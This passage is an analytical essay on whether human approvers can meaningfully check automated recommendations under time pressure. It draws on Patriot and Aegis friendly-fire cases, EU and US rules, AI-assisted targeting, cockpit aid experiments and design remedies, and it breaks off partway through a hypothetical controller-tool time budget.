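Engineers can guarantee the second step by building a system that waits for approval. The third is a prediction about people, and it depends on whether the approver has information that doesn't come from the machine, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

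If each of the five conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only 59%. In practice they tend to fail together, because an emergency leaves less time, cuts off other sources of information and makes refusal look dangerous. All five might then hold in nearly 90% of cases, but the remaining cases would include most of the emergencies.

### What an approver needs

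An approver has independent information if she would see something different when the recommendation is wrong. If a program summarises 50 intelligence reports and she reads only the summary, she may see nothing different. Checking that the summary makes sense may not reveal the error, because a wrong summary can still make sense.

An approver may be good at the job and still be bad at recognising the machine's mistakes, especially if her training included only real alarms. The World Economic Forum article on oversight proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

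Whether an approver has enough time depends on how the cases are spaced as well as on how many there are. Suppose alarms come every five minutes on average and a proper check takes two minutes. The approver is idle more than half the time. But if four alarms arrive together, she can't start on the last one for six minutes, and if it needs an answer within three minutes, she has to skip some of the checking.

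Some decisions in Europe legally require a human reviewer with the authority to refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Regulators say that the restriction still applies if the human review is only a token one, and that the reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the data. An approver also needs a workable alternative. A captain with the authority to reject the airport that a computer recommends still can't do so if she lacks the fuel to reach another.

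Penalties for refusal can be small and unintended. Suppose an approver has to clear 60 cases an hour, approval takes one click, and refusal requires a three-minute explanation. Ten refusals would use up half the hour. She is allowed to refuse, but she'll miss her target if she does it often.

### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft, 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Patriot is an air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings.

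The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They queried it through the Identification Friend or Foe system (IFF), which prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

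The table compares their situation with the five conditions:

| Condition | What the Patriot crew had |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Very little, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Competence | Full training, but on generic threats, with no focus on those specific to Iraq or on false alarms |
| Time | About one minute |
| Authority to refuse | Apparently yes, since the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence |
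| No penalty for refusing | No, because a real missile could have killed them |

The crew's IFF check was not independent of the computer's warning, because the computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't show. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

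The crew could have checked the warning by waiting. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A minute is much longer than the few seconds people get in experiments on haste, but it was too short for a crew who believed that every second of delay increased their danger.

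The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The British list is more useful for preventing a repeat, because some aircraft will always have a broken IFF.

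Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

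Three groups of people agreed, but that proves little if the same feature of the jet's flight misled them all. The published summary doesn't explain what misled them. As with the students who monitored a cockpit in pairs, adding people did not necessarily add independent checks.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks.

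Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far a crew should trust a single warning, as with alarms for rare engine fires. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. But if we count only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, about 18% of the targets that Patriot crews engaged were friendly.

The Army had reason to expect this problem. UPI (2003) describes a 1988 exercise in which the organisers jammed radio and IFF signals, and Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets half the time when the jets strayed into the missile zones. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews could fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, and they did not fire on any allied aircraft. That stricter rule might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down also believed they were defending themselves.

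Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. It also recommended fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and giving crews a better picture of the sky. More control would help only together with these other changes, because an operator with the same misleading display would probably still have fired.

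### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot can both identify a target automatically, then either recommend an engagement for a person to approve or fire unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services used such similar systems so differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

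The Navy also taught its crews to doubt their equipment. A training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF might malfunction and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Lack of time led to the same assumption on the Patriot battery.

The Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* caused a far deadlier accident than either of Patriot's when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

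The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake from the Patriot crews, since they would have done better to trust the machine. If the Army had copied the Navy's practice, it might therefore have traded some errors for others. We can't tell from a few accidents which practice was safer, especially since the two services faced different threats and nobody has published how often each practice prevented a mistake.

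The Navy's emphasis on human judgement didn't prevent a similar accident on 21 December 2024. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also has Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Seck reports the Navy's findings in *Five minutes of chaos*. The network that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks, as had the IFF. The crew believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown". For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the watch captain responsible for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire.

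The investigation found that the *Gettysburg*'s commander had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. He had the authority to refuse, but he lacked correct information about which aircraft were his own. The investigation also found that a long pattern of rushed training contributed to the error.

### What the rules require at the end of 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

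Requiring people to be aware of automation bias asks little of them. When Skitka's group taught students about the two kinds of error, the students followed wrong advice less often but missed just as many problems that the system didn't flag. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border work, and the article doesn't specify how long the checks should take.

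None of this binds providers yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing it along with other duties, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside other products.

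The AI Act excludes military systems and leaves most aircraft equipment to aviation law, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own guidance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team. It asks manufacturers to decide when an explanation should reach the user, taking into account how urgent the situation is. This approach fits cockpits better than a general duty to explain, because a pilot with 10 seconds to act doesn't have time to read an explanation that takes 20. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

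The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023). The Arms Control Association notes that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in September, so any newer version may word the requirement differently.

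The 2023 directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons may therefore fall outside it, even if people act on nearly all its recommendations. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

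Article 14, EASA's concept paper and the 2023 directive set no minimum time for a human check, and they don't require anyone to measure how much wrong advice the approvers catch. One figure for all systems would make little sense, since a loan and a missile launch need different checks, but a rule could require each organisation to measure how much its own approvers catch. Without such a rule, an organisation can comply even if its approvers catch almost nothing.

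### AI-supported targeting in Iran and Gaza

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and recommends targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, says that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and gives a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days. It also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

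Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI tools help people decide faster but "do not replace them or make targeting decisions" (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). He also said that commanders choose targets through a rigorous legal process, but he did not say how long a commander or lawyer spends on each target.

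We also can't tell from the strike rate whether anyone had to hurry. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies figure reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). To judge how rushed the reviewers were, we would need to know how many there were and how much of the work they did in advance.

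In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small" and predicts mistakes as a result. He gives no figure, and he is a policy researcher commenting from outside the process.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) gives a figure of at least 168. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, and reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, so it isn't established that AI contributed. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a reviewer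 using the same records would have approved the strike however much time she had.

In April 2024, the *Guardian* published testimony that Israeli intelligence officers had given to the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

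If the officer's account is accurate, a hard deadline doesn't explain his speed. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a working day. He may have had other duties or a quota, or he may have concluded that a longer look wasn't worth the effort. Scott Bade, an analyst quoted by GZERO Media, says the Israeli military had run tests and was confident in the margin of error. If so, the important decision came earlier, when commanders accepted the error rate for all the targets together.

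Supporters of such systems expect them to spare civilians by being more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI had spared civilians in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, but the timing alone doesn't show that the AI caused the increase. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, a military can't know what share of the targets it approved were mistakes.

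The Pentagon is planning for a smaller human role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded to the report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

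### Lower accuracy and misplaced blame

Even approvers who had everything on the list could make a very good aid's results worse. In several of the luggage-screening experiments, people with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. If a hospital or an army knows that human approval adds errors and keeps it anyway, it is harming people to reassure everyone else.

The best defense of human approval is that people catch failures in cases the system wasn't designed for. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases, including 10 that its designers did not plan for. It gets 5 of the ordinary cases and 8 of the unusual ones wrong, for a total of 13 errors. A human approver catches 2 of the ordinary errors and 6 of the unusual ones, but wrongly refuses 10 good recommendations. The total rises to 15, made up of 5 missed errors and 10 wrong refusals. The approver is still well worth having if the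 errors in unusual cases are the ones that kill people and a wrong refusal causes only a ten-minute delay.

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov caught a failure of this kind. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, and he was right: sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alert. He had independent information, which the Patriot crew lacked, and a few minutes to think.

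His case proves that a person can do this, but it doesn't show how often people do. Evidence from ordinary tasks is less encouraging, since hurried luggage screeners did worst when a weapon was in an unusual place. The reply works only if approvers are good at catching strange failures in the time they get, and an organisation would have to test whether they are.

Another objection concerns blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in a complex automated system may end up bearing most of the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, whether or not anyone intended that. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. On this view, the officer who gets 20 seconds for each target protects the reputation of the people who chose the software and the pace, but does little for the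 people on the list.

The military cases fit this only in part. The Army punished nobody over the Tornado or the F/A-18, and Nathan White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the operators responsible. The Navy relieved the *Gettysburg*'s commander a month after the incident. But the admiral who signed the investigation wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group.

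Defenders of human approval answer that a person must be responsible for the decision. A court can question an officer about why she approved a strike, but it can't try a software company for murder in her place. Someone who knows she will have to answer for a decision may also take more care, though experiments on accountability gave mixed results. These are good reasons to hold a person responsible, but they don't show that it should be the person who gives final approval. If a commander allows 20 seconds for a check that needs ten minutes, his decision makes the check ineffective, and he should answer for the errors it misses. It is fair to blame the approver if she had the information, skill and time to judge the advice and was free to refuse it, but approved it anyway.

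### Automatic action with a right of veto

Some decisions leave no time for approval. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns because the force drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

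The pilot can override the system at any time, but it does not need his approval to act. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, later than an alert pilot would, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out over Arizona and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

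If the person doesn't answer, the action is dropped when it needs her approval but goes ahead when she only has a veto. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right. The operator answers in time in 60% of cases, always correctly.

| Design | Right actions carried out | Right actions missed | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 570 | 380 | 0 |
| Action unless vetoed | 950 | 0 | 20 |
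| Action with no veto | 950 | 0 | 50 |

The veto design does less harm overall unless taking a wrong action is more than 19 times as bad as failing to take a right one. That threshold is the ratio of right to wrong proposals among those she doesn't answer. It stays at 19 whether she answers 90% of the time or 10%, as long as she is equally likely to leave right and wrong proposals unanswered. If conflicting evidence makes her slower to answer when a proposal is wrong, the threshold falls.

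In ground-collision avoidance, a needless pull-up startles the pilot and takes a few seconds, which is clearly less harmful than a fatal crash after a missed one. Pilots of the 737 MAX could also reverse what MCAS did, but its needless actions were dangerous in themselves, and the pilots had to diagnose the fault before they could reverse its actions properly.

Whether a missile battery should fire unless its crew objects depends on the conditions. This rule may save many lives when dozens of enemy missiles are incoming and no friendly aircraft are near. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so the lack of an objection from the crew was a poor reason to fire.

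## Design, training and staffing that protect the check

Few decision aids have as good a record as TCAS, or make mistakes as harmless as a needless pull-up in an F-16, so most organisations will keep relying on a person to check the machine. They can protect that check by changing what the aid displays, how operators train and how much work each operator gets. These remedies also take time, either in the seconds before a decision, when the operator has least to spare, or in the weeks before.

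### Describing the problem or giving an order

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over the surface and the surface loses lift. The two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but pulls back and raises the flaps for a tail stall.

In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder used this problem to compare a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which showed the pilot what to do. Nine commercial pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

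Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but inaccurate information did harm, especially when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. In one example from a report on the wider icing project (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), with results for the two displays combined, pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

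If those rates held for every icing approach, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches, which is worse than with no aid. The aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls. The real threshold may be higher, because pilots might trust a better aid more and check it less.

The status display leaves the pilot a step to do herself, and while doing it she may notice that the shaking she feels doesn't match what the display shows. This matters for ice because she often can't see the tail, yet in a survey from the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

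A command saves the time needed to get from diagnosis to response. Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may suit urgent problems such as a stall, even if some are wrong, and that status displays suit cases with more time or very severe consequences. An icing stall is both urgent and severe, so their two suggestions conflict for the problem they studied. The choice has to depend on the aid's reliability, and 70% is far too low for a command.

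### Explaining the advice

An aid is more transparent if it shows the reasons for its advice and what it predicts will happen if the operator follows it. This could save her time by putting the relevant evidence in one place, or slow her down by giving her more to read.

Tatasciore and Loft tested transparency under two time limits. Their participants managed a group of uninhabited vehicles and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which one to send on each mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Greater transparency improved their accuracy, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. An explanation that takes five seconds to read would use a fifth of the longer limit but more than two-fifths of the shorter one, when people most need the help.

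Operators may also read the explanation instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify an aid's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Greater transparency made them verify less often and did not make their decisions more accurate. When more money was at stake, they verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice. An explanation comes from the aid, so reading it carefully doesn't check the advice against independent evidence.

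Results for these tasks vary. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that transparency improved accuracy, though they note that it can also make people more inclined to agree with the aid. Telling people how confident the aid was did not help. The traffic lights that helped physicians in the follow-up trial came from three other language models, which may be why they were more useful than an aid's stated confidence.

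*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports similarly mixed results from crowdworkers who tried to spot deceptive reviews. Explanations combined with pressure sometimes improved and sometimes worsened their use of the AI's advice, while time pressure had a strong negative effect.

Giving operators a reason to doubt the AI's advice may help more than giving them another reason to accept it. Srinivasan (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people a supporting explanation when their trust in the AI was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and accuracy rose by up to 20%, among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. An operator can use a counter-explanation to decide where to look, which could shorten a check. But these experiments concerned trust, and whether the method works under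 time pressure is a separate question.

### Matching help to the time available

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving advice to people in a hurry. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer first.

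Half of the participants also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. Nothing happened when the second timer reached zero, so it created a sense of urgency but not a hard deadline. The table gives the averages without timers and then with them. Choosing the less effective medicine earns half a mark for accuracy, and advice counts as "flawed" if it recommends either that medicine or the wrong one.

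| Help | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86, then 44 | 66%, then 51% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | 76, then 41 | 77%, then 74% | 41%, then 59% |
| Own answer first | 79, then 55 | 79%, then 76% | 36%, then 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant, and it is better evidence that haste makes people accept flawed advice more often than the results of the face-matching and pathology experiments are. But half of the flawed recommendations were medicines that worked, and hurried people did worse on their own, so some would have made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice. In the researchers' first experiment, where 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer, the rise was only from 51% to 56% and could have been due to chance.

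People accept less flawed advice when they answer before seeing it, but they take longer. In 100 puzzles done under time pressure, about 40 would come with flawed advice. People would accept roughly 24 of those recommendations if they saw the advice first and 18 if they answered first. Answering first adds 14 seconds per puzzle, which comes to just under four minutes for each flawed recommendation they avoid accepting. That time is well spent if a mistake could kill someone, but it isn't available if the whole decision has to be made in 40 seconds.

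Seeing the advice first reduced accuracy more for some people than for others. Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants afterwards into those who accepted more flawed advice and those who accepted less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the first group's accuracy was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The second group was about as accurate either way and faster with the advice first. People's tendency to accept flawed advice was also fairly stable over the session, so an aid could estimate it from early answers and then slow down only those who need it, on hard cases. The experiment did not test this kind of tailoring. The idea comes from patterns found in the data afterwards, so it needs its own trial.

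### Starting before the emergency

A check goes faster if the operator has done part of it before the advice arrives. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their four diversion aids to eight pilots, who faced the same three simulated problems. A hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, produced the recommendations.

The most urgent problem was a passenger with a suspected heart attack, over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots who had followed the continuous hints had often already chosen an airport for an emergency landing. When they also received a recommendation, they decided on average 82 seconds sooner than pilots who received only the recommendation, although the uncertainty range for this difference just includes zero. They were confirming a plan, while the other pilots had to start checking an airport they hadn't considered.

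Preparation helped less after an engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By the time they finished, the aircraft had moved and what they knew about the nearby airports was out of date.

In the third problem, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, which was close and had good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights bound for Hamburg would go there too, and it was running out of room. The aid didn't take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. These are the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

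| Version of the aid | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Information table, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints only | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI is statistically significant. The drop from 6 to 3 when pilots also had hints could easily be chance. This was also the only problem without time pressure, so it shows that professionals can over-rely on an aid when they have plenty of time, but it can't show that continuous hints protect a hurried crew from a bad recommendation.

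The hints introduced their own bias. They marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, one of the better choices. Pilots without hints dismissed the wetness in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots with hints found the red hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe.

The version without AI still put the weather, runways and fuel for every airport in one table, and 30 of the 32 pilots said that such a quick overview was the main benefit of the system. This version led to the fewest poor choices in the Hamburg case and was about as fast as recommendations alone in the medical emergency. After the engine failure, though, its users took 85 to 119 seconds longer than users of the other versions, a delay that is acceptable with an hour of fuel left but not with a fire on board.

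### A spoken assistant in the cockpit

A language model lets a pilot ask a question aloud instead of searching a manual. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tried this in *A Pilot Study* with 23 volunteer pilots in a simulator. Eleven had Claude 3 Opus, a language model released in 2024, which could search aircraft manuals and other aviation documents. The other 12 had LISA, an agent the researchers had built, which monitored the flight, compared it with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

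The pilots flew a fully loaded light aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. On the first flight, the engine had partly failed, and the only sign was that it ran at 2,500 rpm instead of at least 2,650. The safe response was to reject the take-off. All 11 pilots using the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those using LISA avoided the accident.

On the second flight the engine was healthy, but the pilots had to choose the right runway and raise the flaps. Seven of the 11 pilots with the language model crashed, while everyone with LISA cleared the mountains. Nine of the 11 had given up on the language model by then. It gave the other two wrong advice about the flaps, based on what works in most training aircraft, and both crashed.

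Both people who used the model crashed, but two people are too few to establish a crash rate, and five of the nine who didn't use it crashed as well. If the model had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance that both of its users would be among the seven who crashed. The model's wrong answer is better evidence, because many pilots already assumed that the flaps should be partly down, and the answer confirmed a mistake that an independent source might have corrected.

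LISA's advantage on the second flight is too large to be chance, even with so few pilots, but the test suited it. Its warnings draw on accident reports, and the researchers modelled both flights on real accidents. In one example from the study, it first warned the pilot about the dangerous runway and then reminded them about the flaps, the two main traps. LISA also had live flight data and gave advice unprompted, whereas the language model only answered questions, so we can't tell which difference mattered. No group flew without an assistant, so the study can't show whether the language model was worse than having no assistant. It also didn't vary time pressure.

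The researchers also had a stake in the result. They designed the winning system, the losing one and the flights, and three of the six work for the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit*, a favourable profile of Robertson's work, describes the same 23 pilots, so it isn't independent confirmation. Another team should test LISA on emergencies that its designers haven't seen, including some in which its warnings are wrong.

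Claude 3 Opus is far behind the models of late 2026, but language models still make the kind of mistake it made about the flaps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, found that the agents left out steps and that their general knowledge led them to depart from the particular aircraft's requirements.

Stanford (2026) describes an iPad assistant that searches documents for the information a pilot needs. Edwards Air Force Base reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant, to measure its effect on workload and decisions. If such an assistant displays the manual page beside its answer, the pilot can check the answer against the page in a few seconds, which she can't do with a spoken answer alone.

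### Practice, planted errors and workload limits

Operators who rarely see an aid fail at work can see it fail in training. This seemed to help the students in the space capsule experiment, but the researchers didn't vary the deadline. A training programme for hurried work should include failures at a realistic pace. In some of these the aid should give no alert, because lessons about automation bias did little to reduce omission errors. An airline could give crews a late runway change together with a misleading list of beacons. That would be closer to the conditions at Cali than the classroom course that most pilots at the airline involved had attended. Such training takes simulator hours but no time from the decision itself, and its benefit under time pressure is unproven.

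Airports already plant test cases in luggage screening. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she misses it, the software records the miss. With the tests, weapons appear often enough that she keeps expecting them, and her employer can measure miss rates on both busy and quiet shifts. Two tests an hour at 30 seconds each would take less than 2% of her time.

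To measure how much screeners rely on an aid, the airport would also have to make the aid mark some of these bags as safe. This works because the weapon isn't real and a screener who spots it loses only a few seconds. False advice about two real aircraft could cause a collision, so a control centre would have to plant the errors in a simulator or in recorded traffic, where controllers know they are being tested.

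Limits on cases per hour help give people time to check each piece of advice. They have to allow for checks that take longer than usual and for cases that arrive together. Air traffic managers already restrict how many aircraft enter a sector, and a similar limit could apply to pieces of advice. Each case above the limit has to wait or go to someone else, which reduces output or requires more staff.

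An aid can also force the operator to pause. Srinivasan found that well-timed forced pauses reduced over-reliance, and Zhang and colleagues cite other studies in which waiting times worked but annoyed people. However, if a reviewer handles 60 cases an hour and the aid adds 10 seconds to each, the pauses take up 10 minutes of that hour. Unless her target drops to about 51 cases, she has to make up the time elsewhere, probably by checking less. If the evidence conflicts in one case in ten, pausing only on those cases would take one minute.

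Lifting the limits for a busy season could do lasting harm. In both Swaroop's first experiment and the earlier target identification study, people who had worked under time pressure kept their habits after the pressure ended.

Extra staff help only if they provide a separate check, and the student pairs who shared a screen did not provide one. A second person needs her own evidence, her own time and a rule for when to take over.

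### A safe default when nobody can check

An organisation can decide in advance what operators should do if there is no time for a useful check. A crew can go around, a controller can leave an aircraft at its present level and a doctor can postpone a procedure that isn't urgent. This default should apply as soon as the remaining time falls below a set limit, because people in a hurry may not notice that they are doing worse, as in the face-matching experiment.

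If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong action would be more than 20 times as bad as a delay, delaying is better than following the aid unchecked. But delaying also has risks. A go-around burns fuel, and aircraft in holding patterns add to a controller's work. A default of delaying therefore needs a limit, such as the fuel level at which the crew must stop holding and land.

A written rule won't be enough. Airline crews seldom obey the go-around rule, and every pilot who had the language model at Telluride took off, although they were allowed to refuse. Operators have to practise the default and be able to use it without being penalised. Some emergencies, such as an imminent collision, have no safe default, so the organisation needs an aid reliable enough to obey or one that acts by itself for those.

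The evidence for these remedies under time pressure is uneven:

| Remedy | What pays for it | Test under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Status display instead of commands | Seconds in the decision | Yes, in urgent simulated icing |
| Greater transparency | Seconds in the decision | Yes, it helped but haste still did harm |
| Own answer before the advice | Seconds in the decision | Yes, with and without timers |
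| Help matched to person and case | Seconds on some decisions | Only a search through existing data |
| Continuous hints | Attention in quiet periods | Yes for speed, no for over-reliance |
| Practice with aid failures | Training hours | Proposed; tested without different deadlines |
| Planted wrong advice | A little of each shift | Proposed; airports plant weapons, not advice |
| Limits on cases and protected review time | Output or staff | Proposed |
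| Safe default | Delay | Proposed for unchecked advice |

### A specification for conflict advice

The following hypothetical, untested specification describes a tool for controllers who handle aircraft at cruising altitude. The tool predicts when two aircraft will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, and suggests which of them should turn or change level. A control centre would have to replace the times below with its own measurements.

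The time budget works backwards from the moment the aircraft would lose their separation:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert and find both aircraft | 10 |
| Check the advice, in a slow case | 50 |
| Give the instruction and hear the read-back | 10 |
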